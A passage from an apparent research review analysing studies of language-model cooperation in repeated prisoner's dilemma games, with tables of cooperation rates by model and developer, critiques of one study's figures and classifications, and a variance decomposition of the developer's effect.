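| Product line | Opponents | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus | Fixed strategies | Opus 4.5 70.4%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Fixed strategies | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
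| Anthropic, Haiku | Models and fixed strategies | Haiku 4.5 39.8% |
| OpenAI, full size | Fixed strategies | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| OpenAI, Mini | Models and fixed strategies | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | Models and fixed strategies | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| Google, Pro | Fixed strategies | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
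| Google, Flash | Models and fixed strategies | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, 2.5 Flash 28.5%, 3 Flash 56.8% |
| DeepSeek | Models and fixed strategies | V3 31.0%, R1 36.6% |
| Alibaba | Models and fixed strategies | Qwen 3.5 Flash 49.4% |
| Mistral | Models and fixed strategies | Ministral 14B 37.5% |
| Meta | Models and fixed strategies | Llama 3.3 70B 19.9% |

### Changes between generations

Affonso describes the drop from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano as a fall "across four model generations", but GPT-5 Nano is also a smaller class of model. The fall is still steep within each class, from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent for the Mini models and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent for the Nano models.

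The opponents' behaviour does not explain the fall in cooperation. Even after an opponent had just cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 10.5 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for GPT-4o Mini.

In OpenAI's full-size models, by contrast, cooperation fell from 53.7 per cent in GPT-4.1 to 23.0 per cent in GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 per cent in GPT-5.4, whose confidence interval overlaps with that of GPT-4.1. Cooperation rose over three successive Google Flash models but fell by about 20 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It hardly changed in Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, although each comparison covers only one update.

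These shifts matter to companies that upgrade their models. Affonso gives the example of a business that moves from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and gets a model that defects "33 times more frequently". That figure is wrong. GPT-5 Mini defected about twice as often as GPT-4o Mini (in 93.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 49.7 per cent) and cooperated about one-eighth as often. The factor of 33 is roughly the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

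In the study where models wrote complete strategies for a simulation, Zúñiga Bolívar found that the later GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models. When the models also criticised and rewrote their strategies, the cooperative attitude took over in 70 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's simulations, against 48 per cent for ChatGPT-4o in the earlier study. The models wrote cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies on request, so the simulation measured which of them did best rather than which the model would choose. These results therefore do not show that OpenAI reversed the fall.

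*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested two models released since Affonso's study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5. They played a *collective-risk dilemma*, in which a group must jointly contribute enough to avoid a loss. The results for mixed groups depended heavily on which two models were paired. These results cannot be used to extend Affonso's trends, because the game is different and earlier versions of most of the models were not tested in it.

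### Replies to cooperation and defection

Affonso also sorted the models into types based on how often each one cooperated after its opponent had cooperated in the previous round and how often it cooperated after its opponent had defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
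| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders are harder to tell from each other than from models that always defect. Both types cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation, and a grudge-holder cooperates less than 3 per cent of the time after a defection. By that rule GPT-4.1 is a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181, so a difference of about three moves puts them in different types. The contrast between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash is more reliable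 because each rate is based on about 2,000 defections.

Affonso compares the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but a perfect tit-for-tat player would also count as a grudge-holder, because it never cooperates right after its opponent defects. The two strategies differ only once the opponent returns to cooperation, and Affonso's measure combines those rounds with all other rounds that follow the opponent's cooperation. Testing whether Gemini 3 Flash holds a grudge would require an opponent that defects once and then cooperates, like the one Akata and colleagues used for GPT-4.

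Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated, which no other model did. Affonso says the pattern matches no known heuristic and could come from contrarian reasoning or from the model's preference training. But a familiar strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, could also explain it. A player following this rule defects again after exploiting a cooperator but cooperates after mutual defection, so a model that mostly defects and sometimes follows the rule would show Llama's pattern. Pooling the games could also produce the pattern if Llama happened to cooperate more in games where opponents often defected. Separate response profiles for each game, including the model's own previous move, would help to decide between these explanations.

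### The last round

The prompt included the number of rounds, so a model could identify when defection had become safe. The frontier models differed sharply at that point.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
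| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of 72 matches, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in none of 61. The two models had cooperated at almost the same rate one round earlier.

The figure of 57 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 reflects its opponents' play rather than indecision. These opponents included programs that defect constantly or retaliate for long periods, and Claude nearly always defected against an opponent that had just defected. Its rate in round ten is almost the same as in round nine, as one would expect from a player that keeps replying in kind and ignores the end of the match.

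Affonso interprets this as "terminal-value cooperation", meaning that the model values cooperation for its own sake. But a habit of copying the opponent's last move would produce the same numbers even if the model didn't value cooperation. The written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit throughout, which fits Affonso's reading but does not prove it. An experimenter could run otherwise identical matches with and without the last round marked in the prompt. If Claude still cooperated when its reasoning showed it had noticed that the round was the last, the habit explanation would be less plausible.

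De Melo and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their experiment it cooperated with generous partners in the last round, which is good evidence of a stable tendency because the two studies used different payoffs, game lengths and opponents. GPT-4.1's defection at the end resembles GPT-5.2's in their experiment.

Gemini is less consistent across the two studies. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in Affonso's last rounds, but the Gemini 3 model in the other experiment always did so when a generous partner also had a good reputation. One of that model's explanations counts the 19 rounds remaining, so it had information about the game's length. Affonso's models received no information about reputation, which may explain why Gemini 3 Pro did not cooperate.

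Affonso regards Claude as the safer partner because it does not exploit trust in the last round, when its partner can no longer retaliate. But de Melo and colleagues point out that someone who knows which model they face can time a defection accordingly, and that a model that cooperates to the end is the easiest target.

### Does the developer predict cooperation?

The models' rates average about 60 per cent for Anthropic, 35 for Google and 30 for OpenAI. Affonso's summary gives slightly lower averages, although they should follow from the same rates. These averages are the main support for calling the developer the dominant predictor. Affonso did not run a formal test, saying there were too few models per developer, and did not calculate how much of the variation developers account for.

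We can infer little about a model from the fact that OpenAI made it, since the company's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent. Google's range from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have one model each, so for them we can't separate differences between developers from differences between models.

All four of Anthropic's frontier models cooperated more than any other developer's frontier models, and they are within 2.5 points of each other. This is the best evidence in the study for a trait shared within a family. Among the cheaper models, however, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash all cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5.

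Anthropic's frontier models and Haiku differ by about 30 points, but they also faced different opponents. Fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat open with cooperation and respond well to it. The cheaper models also played GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which almost always defect. Opponents had cooperated in 72.4 per cent of the rounds Claude Opus 4.6 was replying to, compared with 50.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

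A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. After the opening round, a model's cooperation rate is

q × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − q) × (rate after defection),

where q is the share of previous rounds in which the opponent cooperated. With the figures above, this gives:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.724 × 92.8 + 0.276 × 4.5 = 68.4 per cent
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.501 × 68.5 + 0.499 × 5.1 = 36.9 per cent
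- Claude Haiku 4.5 with the first model's value of q: 0.724 × 68.5 + 0.276 × 5.1 = 51.0 per cent

The more cooperative opponents would therefore close about 14 points of the 31.5-point gap. The calculation isn't exact, because a model's own play partly affects how its opponents behave. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates more with a player that cooperates more. The calculation also assumes that Haiku would reply to a cooperative program as it replied to a cooperative model. Still, it suggests that nearly half the gap could come from the design. The rest could reflect a real difference between large and small Claude models.

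Affonso also looked for signs of the developer in the models' written reasoning. The method counted the words in 41,520 pieces of reasoning, giving more weight to rarer words, and used the counts to measure how far apart the models were. A *silhouette score* then compared each model's average distance a to models from the same developer with its average distance b to all other models:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

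The score is close to 1 if a developer's models write very similarly, 0 if they are as close to other developers' models as to each other, and negative if they are closer to other developers' models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, meaning they were about half as far from each other as from other developers' models. OpenAI's averaged −0.60, meaning they were about two and a half times as far from each other as from other developers' models. Over all developers, the score was 0.001.

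Models from different developers were on average 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer. Without Anthropic's models, the ratio was 1.0, so among the other companies, two models from the same developer wrote no more alike on average than two from different developers.

Even for Anthropic's models, the result is about vocabulary. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Models that write alike can still play differently, as Haiku and Opus did.

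Affonso suggests that the cause is *constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method of training models with feedback based on written principles, but grants that the data cannot confirm this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32.2 per cent of last rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9 per cent. Even if constitutional training makes models cooperate to the end, something else must explain the difference between these two.

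*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) makes a similar claim about Chinese developers. The study repeated the strategy-writing experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the strategies into code, so a model's own coding ability could no longer affect its result. The aggressive attitude took over in 1 per cent of simulations for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the six pairs of models differed significantly.

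The models clearly differ, but the study tested only one from each company, so its conclusion that cooperation is set at the company level does not follow. Zúñiga Bolívar planned to use Kimi K2.6 but switched to K2.5 because it was cheaper and faster, reasoning that both came from Moonshot. The switch was justified only if models from the same company behave alike, which Affonso's figures for OpenAI and Google contradict.

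How cooperative Claude is also depends on what it is told about the other player. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT defected at every level. Claude's cooperation reached 70 per cent at 80 per cent similarity, then fell back to zero at higher levels, which made it one of the least cooperative models when the opponent was fully similar.

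### Comparison with the 2025 tournaments

Affonso's study and the tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros both tested GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so comparing the results can show how much the same model's behavior changes with the experiment.

| Model | Tournament, 10% ending probability | Tournament, 25% | Affonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 28.5% |

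GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both studies. Compared with the tournament with the 10 per cent ending probability, GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate was about 37 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 57 points lower, so the gap between them grew from 2.4 to 21.8 points.

Less cooperative opponents can explain only part of the fall in cooperation. In Affonso's data, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67.2 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 54.0 per cent of the time. At those rates, both models would have cooperated far less than they did in the tournaments even if their opponents had cooperated in every round. In the tournaments, both continued mutual cooperation about 99 per cent of the time, so they must have responded to cooperation differently in the two settings.

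Their responses to defection barely changed. GPT-4o Mini cooperated after 18.3 per cent of defections in Affonso's data. In the 10 per cent tournament, it had cooperated 15.5 per cent of the time after being exploited and 8.9 per cent of the time after mutual defection.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the models were less willing to reward cooperation in Affonso's games. The tournaments used one version of the prisoner's dilemma, while Affonso pooled ten games, some with a stronger temptation to defect. The tournament prompt asked for a C or a D, and Affonso's prompt used neutral letters. The tournament prompt also told the models to maximise their total score, but that should have reduced cooperation, so it doesn't help explain why cooperation was higher in the tournaments.

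The tournaments also ended at random, while Affonso's matches had a known last round. In a ten-round game, defecting only in the last round would lower a model's cooperation rate by at most 10 percentage points. But a known ending can also affect earlier rounds, and Affonso describes a steady decline in GPT-4o Mini's cooperation over the match.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested the effect of the ending directly. Six models played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted one, two or four rounds, and others in which a random draw decided whether the game continued. The researchers chose the probabilities so that the random games had the same expected lengths as the fixed ones.

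| Model | Known: 1 round | Known: 2 | Known: 4 | Random: 1 expected | Random: 2 | Random: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 37.5% | 46.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |

The random ending raised Claude 3.5's cooperation by more than 60 points at every length, even when the probability of continuing was zero, which is the same game as a single round with a known end. The incentives in those two games are identical, so the wording must have made the difference. GPT-4o's cooperation rose by about 10 points at the two shorter lengths and fell by about 10 at the longest.

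If GPT-4o Mini resembles GPT-4o, the ending rule probably doesn't explain most of its 37-point fall. But the rule could greatly affect comparisons between companies. Zheng and colleagues conclude that only the Claude family cooperates consistently, which is true in their matches with random endings. In the matches with a known length of four rounds, GPT-4o cooperated more than either Claude model.

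The largest discrepancy is in Claude's forgiveness. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6 per cent of the time after being exploited in the tournament that included it. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated after only 4 to 5 per cent of their opponents' defections, and Sonnet 4.5 after 8.8 per cent.

The studies define forgiveness differently, which accounts for some of this gap of roughly 58 points. Affonso's definition includes rounds after mutual defection, where Claude 3 Haiku's rate was 39.7 per cent, so its forgiveness on that definition would be between 39.7 and 62.6 per cent. The difference in definition can therefore explain at most 23 points of the gap, leaving at least 35.

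The opponents and the game could explain some of the rest. In the tournaments, GPT-4o Mini's forgiveness changed by 32 points when its opponents changed. No Claude model took part in both studies, so there is no equally direct way to check how much Claude's rate depends on the experiment.

The model version probably matters as well. Claude 3 Haiku is several generations older than the Claude models in Affonso's study, and the closest match by size, Claude Haiku 4.5, forgave only 5.1 per cent of defections. A newer Claude model can be unforgiving even without a known last round, since Claude Sonnet 4 never forgave exploitation in the tests by Pal and colleagues, which used random endings. But Sonnet 4 did cooperate after mutual defection, while the Claude models in Affonso's study seldom cooperated after any defection by the opponent. Running Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 against the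 same programs, with the same prompt and ending rule, would show how much of the change comes from the models.

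## Splitting the differences between developer, model and chance

Affonso claims that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation, explaining more of the variance than size, reasoning ability or generation. Showing this requires a *variance share*, the fraction of the differences between models that goes with the developer. But the table cited in support gives only averages and ranges.

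Differences between developers account for about 40 per cent of the variation in the 25 models' cooperation rates, which are all public. Without Anthropic's models, that share falls to about 11 per cent, which is less than random groupings of the same models would give on average.

### A simple model of a game score

Statisticians split a score into parts that add up. For one model playing one match of one game, the sum could be

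score = μ + D + M + G + I + e

- μ is the overall mean, the average score across all developers, models and games.
- D is the developer term, which is how far the average of that developer's models lies above or below μ.
- M is the term for the model within its developer, or how far this model lies from its developer's average.
- G is the game term. It is negative for a game in which models generally cooperate less than usual.
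- I is the model-by-game interaction. It covers whatever is peculiar to this model in this game, once its general leaning and the game's usual level are taken out.
- e is noise, the variation between matches when the same model plays the same game again. It also absorbs differences between opponents unless they get a term of their own.

GPT-5 Nano illustrates the first three terms. The 25 models in Affonso's study cooperated 39.4 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's models averaged 9.8 percentage points below that, and GPT-5 Nano was 28.1 points below the OpenAI average, so its rate is 39.4 − 9.8 − 28.1 = 1.5 per cent.

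If the terms vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance, and each term's share is its variance divided by that total. A tendency that holds across games would show up as a large variance for D or M and a small one for I. If the variance for I is large, calling a model "cooperative" means little without naming the game.

If each model plays each game only once, an odd result could be a real quirk of that model in that game or just luck, so separating the interaction from noise requires repeated play. Reasoning tests are not games, but they give some idea of how large each effect might be. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between whole repeat runs made up only 0.6 per cent of the variance when models were compared, far less than question difficulty or the interactions between models and tasks. But 26.7 per cent of the variance had no identified source, and that would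 include luck on single questions.

Affonso's published table has one rate per model, averaged over ten cooperation games, so it can separate only the effect of the developer from that of the model. Noise makes up less than 2 per cent of the variance between models in these averages, judging by the spread between matches and the number of matches.

### The developer's share of cooperation

The calculation compares two sums of squares. The first measures how far the developers' averages lie from the overall average, with each developer counted once per model. Anthropic has six models, so it contributes 6 × (60.15 − 39.36)² = 2,592. The second measures how far each model lies from its own developer's average. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time, so it contributes (71.5 − 60.15)² = 129, and Anthropic's models together contribute 1,277.

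| Developer | Models | Average rate | Between developers | Within developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 60.2% | 2,592 | 1,277 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 29.6% | 763 | 3,028 |
| Google | 6 | 35.3% | 97 | 1,752 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | 62 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 101 | 0 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 379 | 0 |
| All (before rounding) | 25 | 39.4% | 3,997 | 6,072 |

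The developer's share is 3,997 / (3,997 + 6,072), or 39.7 per cent.

This share is less impressive than it sounds, because even meaningless groups would have a share above zero. For example, Meta has only one model, so that model matches Meta's average perfectly. Shuffling the developers' names randomly among the models would give an average share of (groups − 1) / (models − 1), which here is 6/24, or 25 per cent.

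Without Anthropic, the overall average drops to 32.8 per cent, and the sums between and within developers fall to 586 and 4,796. The developer's share is then 10.9 per cent, lower than the 28 per cent that shuffled names would give on average. Most of the 586 comes from Alibaba, Mistral and Meta, which have one model each. If we compare only OpenAI and Google, the share is 2.3 per cent.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. The reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played almost exactly like the standard versions. Leaving out these near-duplicates raises the developer's share from 40 to 45 per cent.

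### The same calculation for the test design

Nine frontier models in Affonso's study played only against fixed strategies, while 16 cheaper models also played against each other. This split accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in cooperation, almost as much as the developer does, even though it has only two groups. A random split into groups of these sizes would account for about 4 per cent.

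Four of the nine frontier models are Anthropic's but only two of the 16 cheaper ones are, so part of the 40 per cent credited to developers may come from differences in opponents or between large and small models. Calculating the developer's share separately for each set of models avoids this problem.

| Models compared | Developer's share | Average for shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 40% | 25% |
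| All except Anthropic's | 11% | 28% |
| 9 frontier models | 69% | 25% |
| 16 cheaper models | 26% | 40% |

Among the frontier models, which faced the same kinds of opponents, the developer matters a great deal. Anthropic's four models took the top four places, which would happen in one of 126 random orderings. But OpenAI's three frontier models and Google's two overlap so much that the developer accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences among these five models. Among the cheaper models, there is no sign of a developer effect.

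So the data show that Anthropic's large models cooperated at similarly high rates, which is a much narrower claim than Affonso's. They don't show that knowing a model's developer generally helps to predict how it will play.

### Why seven developers are too few

The 40 per cent figure applies to these 25 models. Estimating how much developers matter in general requires a *random-effects* model, which treats the seven companies as a sample from a larger population of developers. This means estimating the variance of D from seven averages.

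Those averages would differ somewhat even if developers had no effect, because each company happens to have released different models. The usual correction divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom:

- Between developers: 3,997 / 6 = 666
- Within developers: 6,072 / 18 = 337

The second figure estimates the variance of M. Dividing the difference between the two figures by 3.2, the effective number of models per developer, gives an estimate of 102 for the variance of D. The developer's share is now 102 / (102 + 337), or 23 per cent. Without Anthropic, the estimate for D is negative, which statisticians treat as zero.

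Even the 23 per cent is very uncertain. In a standard F test, the ratio of 666 to 337 is 1.97, below the 2.66 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the full data are compatible with no developer effect.

Estimating the developer's share more precisely would require data from more developers; more matches would not help much. If the seven developers' true averages followed a bell curve and we knew each one exactly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their variance would still run from 0.42 to 4.85 times the estimate. Given the figures above, the developer's share could then be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because we do not know the averages exactly.

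A study also needs several models per developer. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) studies how language models score the same texts and treats its seven providers as a sample. Its statistical model has a term for the provider but none for the individual language model, so a provider's habit would look the same as a habit of one of its models.

### Two studies outside games

Larger studies have used these methods on other kinds of behaviour. The two below do not involve games, so their percentages do not measure cooperation, but they show what can be learned from the different terms.

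In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked whether language models have individual traits or only general habits in how they respond. A model that rates every word high for emotional intensity may just tend to give high scores, whereas one that consistently rates particular words as unusually intense has something more like a personality.

They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, moral or masculine a word is. Each model gave each rating five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings in total. For each scale, they then split the ratings into four parts:

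rating = mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term captures what all ten models agree on, which the paper confusingly calls "trait". It accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance on average. The interaction between model and word, which Kriegmair and Wulff regard as true individuality, accounted for 16.9 per cent. The remaining 51 per cent was noise and the model term, which is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The interaction's share ranged from 4.8 per cent for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for ratings of its association with men or women.

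To check that the interaction was real, they simulated data without one 100 times for each scale and fitted the same statistical model. The false interactions never accounted for more than 0.033 per cent of the variance. They also tried to predict a model's peculiarities on one scale from peculiarities on the other 13. Predictions based on the model's own peculiarities explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as those based on other models' peculiarities.

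In games, the general tendency is the more interesting part. A model that cooperates more than others in every game has a strategic tendency in the plainest sense, although Kriegmair and Wulff would call the same kind of pattern in word ratings a bias.

Kriegmair and Wulff did not include a developer term. They could hardly have estimated one, because their ten models came from eight organisations and only Alibaba and OpenAI had two each.

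Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did include one. They wanted to know whether leading companies have private techniques that make their models better, or simply use more computing power. Their data cover 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression was

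ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log(compute) + period + developer + model

where y is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing. The left side stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores are harder to change. The last term is simply whatever the others leave unexplained.

Compute and developer overlap, since some companies train much larger models than others. Whichever factor enters the regression first gets credit for the overlap. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a *Shapley decomposition*, which tries every order and averages the credit each factor receives. The shares were:

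| Source | Share of variance in scores |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Release period | about 7% |
| Developer | 13.7% |
| Individual model | 47.4% |

The developer's share was larger in some of the smaller samples, reaching 34 per cent. But models from the same company also varied widely. After adjusting for compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

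Mertens and colleagues point out that the individual model term also includes a company's own techniques when these change over time. In games, too, the difference between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini counts as variation within OpenAI, although OpenAI's training decisions may well have caused it. A low developer share means that a company's models do not resemble each other much, but the company's training may still have a large effect on them.

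### Why these models can't identify a cause in training

A high developer share wouldn't identify the cause either. Suppose the models of one company, Firm 1, cooperate 60 per cent of the time and those of Firm 2 cooperate 30 per cent of the time. Each firm trains its own base models and then fine-tunes them on its own data. If the effects add up, all we know is that

difference due to base + difference due to later training = 30 points.

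The base could account for all 30 points, none of them, or even 50, with later training taking away 20. These possibilities fit the data equally well. Testing more models from the two firms in more games would not show which is right, because every new model would combine the same two causes in the same way.

Statistical software may still return an answer. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, shows how misleading that answer can be, using AI coding agents instead of games. A coding agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Bulut analysed 166 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to estimate how much each part contributed to their ability. The agents used 111 models, 93 of which appeared in only one scaffold.

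Across all 166 agents, the scaffold seemed to account for 38 per cent of the variance in ability. But for most agents, the data could not separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, so the split depended mainly on the statistical model's starting assumptions. Bulut then analysed a subset of 35 agents in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. In that group, the scaffold accounted for 14 per cent of the variance and the model for 81 per cent. These figures are imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent for the scaffold, but they are based on comparisons in the data.

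### Models made by two organisations

Researchers need the same kind of overlap to separate the effects of the base model from those of later training. For example, Firm 2 might apply its usual fine-tuning to Firm 1's base model and get a model that cooperates 50 per cent of the time.

| | Later training by Firm 1 | Later training by Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Base from Firm 1** | 60% | 50% |
| **Base from Firm 2** | not tested | 30% |

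The two models in the top row have the same base, so the 10-point difference comes from later training. The two in the right-hand column had the same later training, so their 20-point difference comes from the base. If the effects add up, the missing model should cooperate 40 per cent of the time. If it cooperated 60 per cent of the time, the effect of later training would depend on the base, and no single number would describe how much each contributes.

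The next table sets the three mixed lineages that Liu and colleagues studied beside two that stayed with one organisation.

| Lineage | Base model from | Later training by |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Allen Institute for AI |
| Tülu 3 | Meta (Llama 3.1) | Allen Institute for AI |
| SmolLM2 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Zephyr | Mistral | Hugging Face |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Nvidia |

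If Tülu 3 played like OLMo 3 and unlike Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, that would point to the Allen Institute's later training. If it played like Meta's version, the Llama base would be the more likely source. Zephyr, which Hugging Face trained from a Mistral base, can be compared in the same way with Mistral's own chat model and Hugging Face's SmolLM2. SmolLM2 is much smaller than Zephyr, though, so size could also explain a difference between them.

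These five lineages do not fill the whole table, because each base appears with only one organisation's later training. Testing a base model before and after that training shows what the training changed, but not whether another company's training would have changed the same base in the same way. Testing that would require adding models such as Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B, which shares its base with Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade.

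Nvidia's model scored 71.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, and Alibaba's scored 58.3 per cent, according to Nvidia's report, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Later training must have caused the gap unless the two companies' test conditions differed. Comparing the same two models in a game would show whether later training also changes how much they cooperate.

Even then, "later training by Nvidia" covers multiple possible causes, including example answers, human-feedback training and several further rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's models wrote many of the example answers, including those for the mathematics and programming questions, and an Alibaba model helped to filter out poor ones. If Nvidia's model became more cooperative at this stage, the habit might have come from DeepSeek's models.

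The Allen Institute and Hugging Face each did the later training for two of the base models in the table, but neither used the same data for both. A difference between the two resulting models therefore need not come from their bases. Fine-tuning both bases on each of the two datasets, with the rest of the training unchanged, would separate the effect of the base from that of the data.

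## Whether a tendency survives new wording, new stakes and a new game

It makes sense to check that a tendency persists when the prompt changes before looking for the training stage that produced it. Most experiments measure cooperation with one set of payoffs, described in English. If one model cooperates more than another when a betrayal means losing ten points but less when it means losing a thousand, there is no general difference in cooperation between them to trace to training.

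A new currency, language or cover story leaves the logic of the game unchanged, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should ignore it. This doesn't apply to a new objective in a wargame or a shorter record of past rounds, which change the player's goals or information. Moving to another game is a harder test because the best choice may change, so researchers have to work out what the same tendency would look like under the new rules.

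### New units and new languages

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described two suspects under interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties that the players had to keep low. Each suspect received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000, so the penalty for mutual defection ranged from 0.06 to 6,000.

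Multiplying every penalty by the same number is like switching from dollars to cents. Whatever the multiplier, defecting is the dominant action and saves twice as much against a defector as against a cooperator. Game theory therefore predicts that the multiplier will have no effect on behavior, which makes this an unusually clean test. The prediction assumes that players care only about the penalties. A model that also gave some weight to loyalty between the suspects could reasonably act differently when the penalties were trivial.

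Each model played in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 10,000 matches and 200,000 decisions. The table shows each model's average cooperation rate and how much it changed. The language figures are averages of the published rates over the ten payoff scales.

| Model | Average | Lowest and highest payoff scale | Lowest and highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.5% | 37.1% to 45.2% | 24% (Vietnamese) to 57% (Chinese) |
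| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60.6% | 43.8% to 68.0% | 46% (Arabic) to 80% (English) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.1% | 68.2% to 87.2% | 71% (English) to 84% (Arabic) |
| Qwen3 235B | 43.5% | 39.9% to 49.4% | 37% (French) to 47% (Vietnamese) |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.3% | 27.4% to 91.0% | 59% (Arabic) to 84% (Vietnamese) |

The highest and lowest rates will always differ a little by chance. To measure how much, Han and colleagues shuffled the payoff scales among the matches 2,000 times. For four models, no shuffle produced a gap as wide as the observed one, and for Claude only about one in 400 did.

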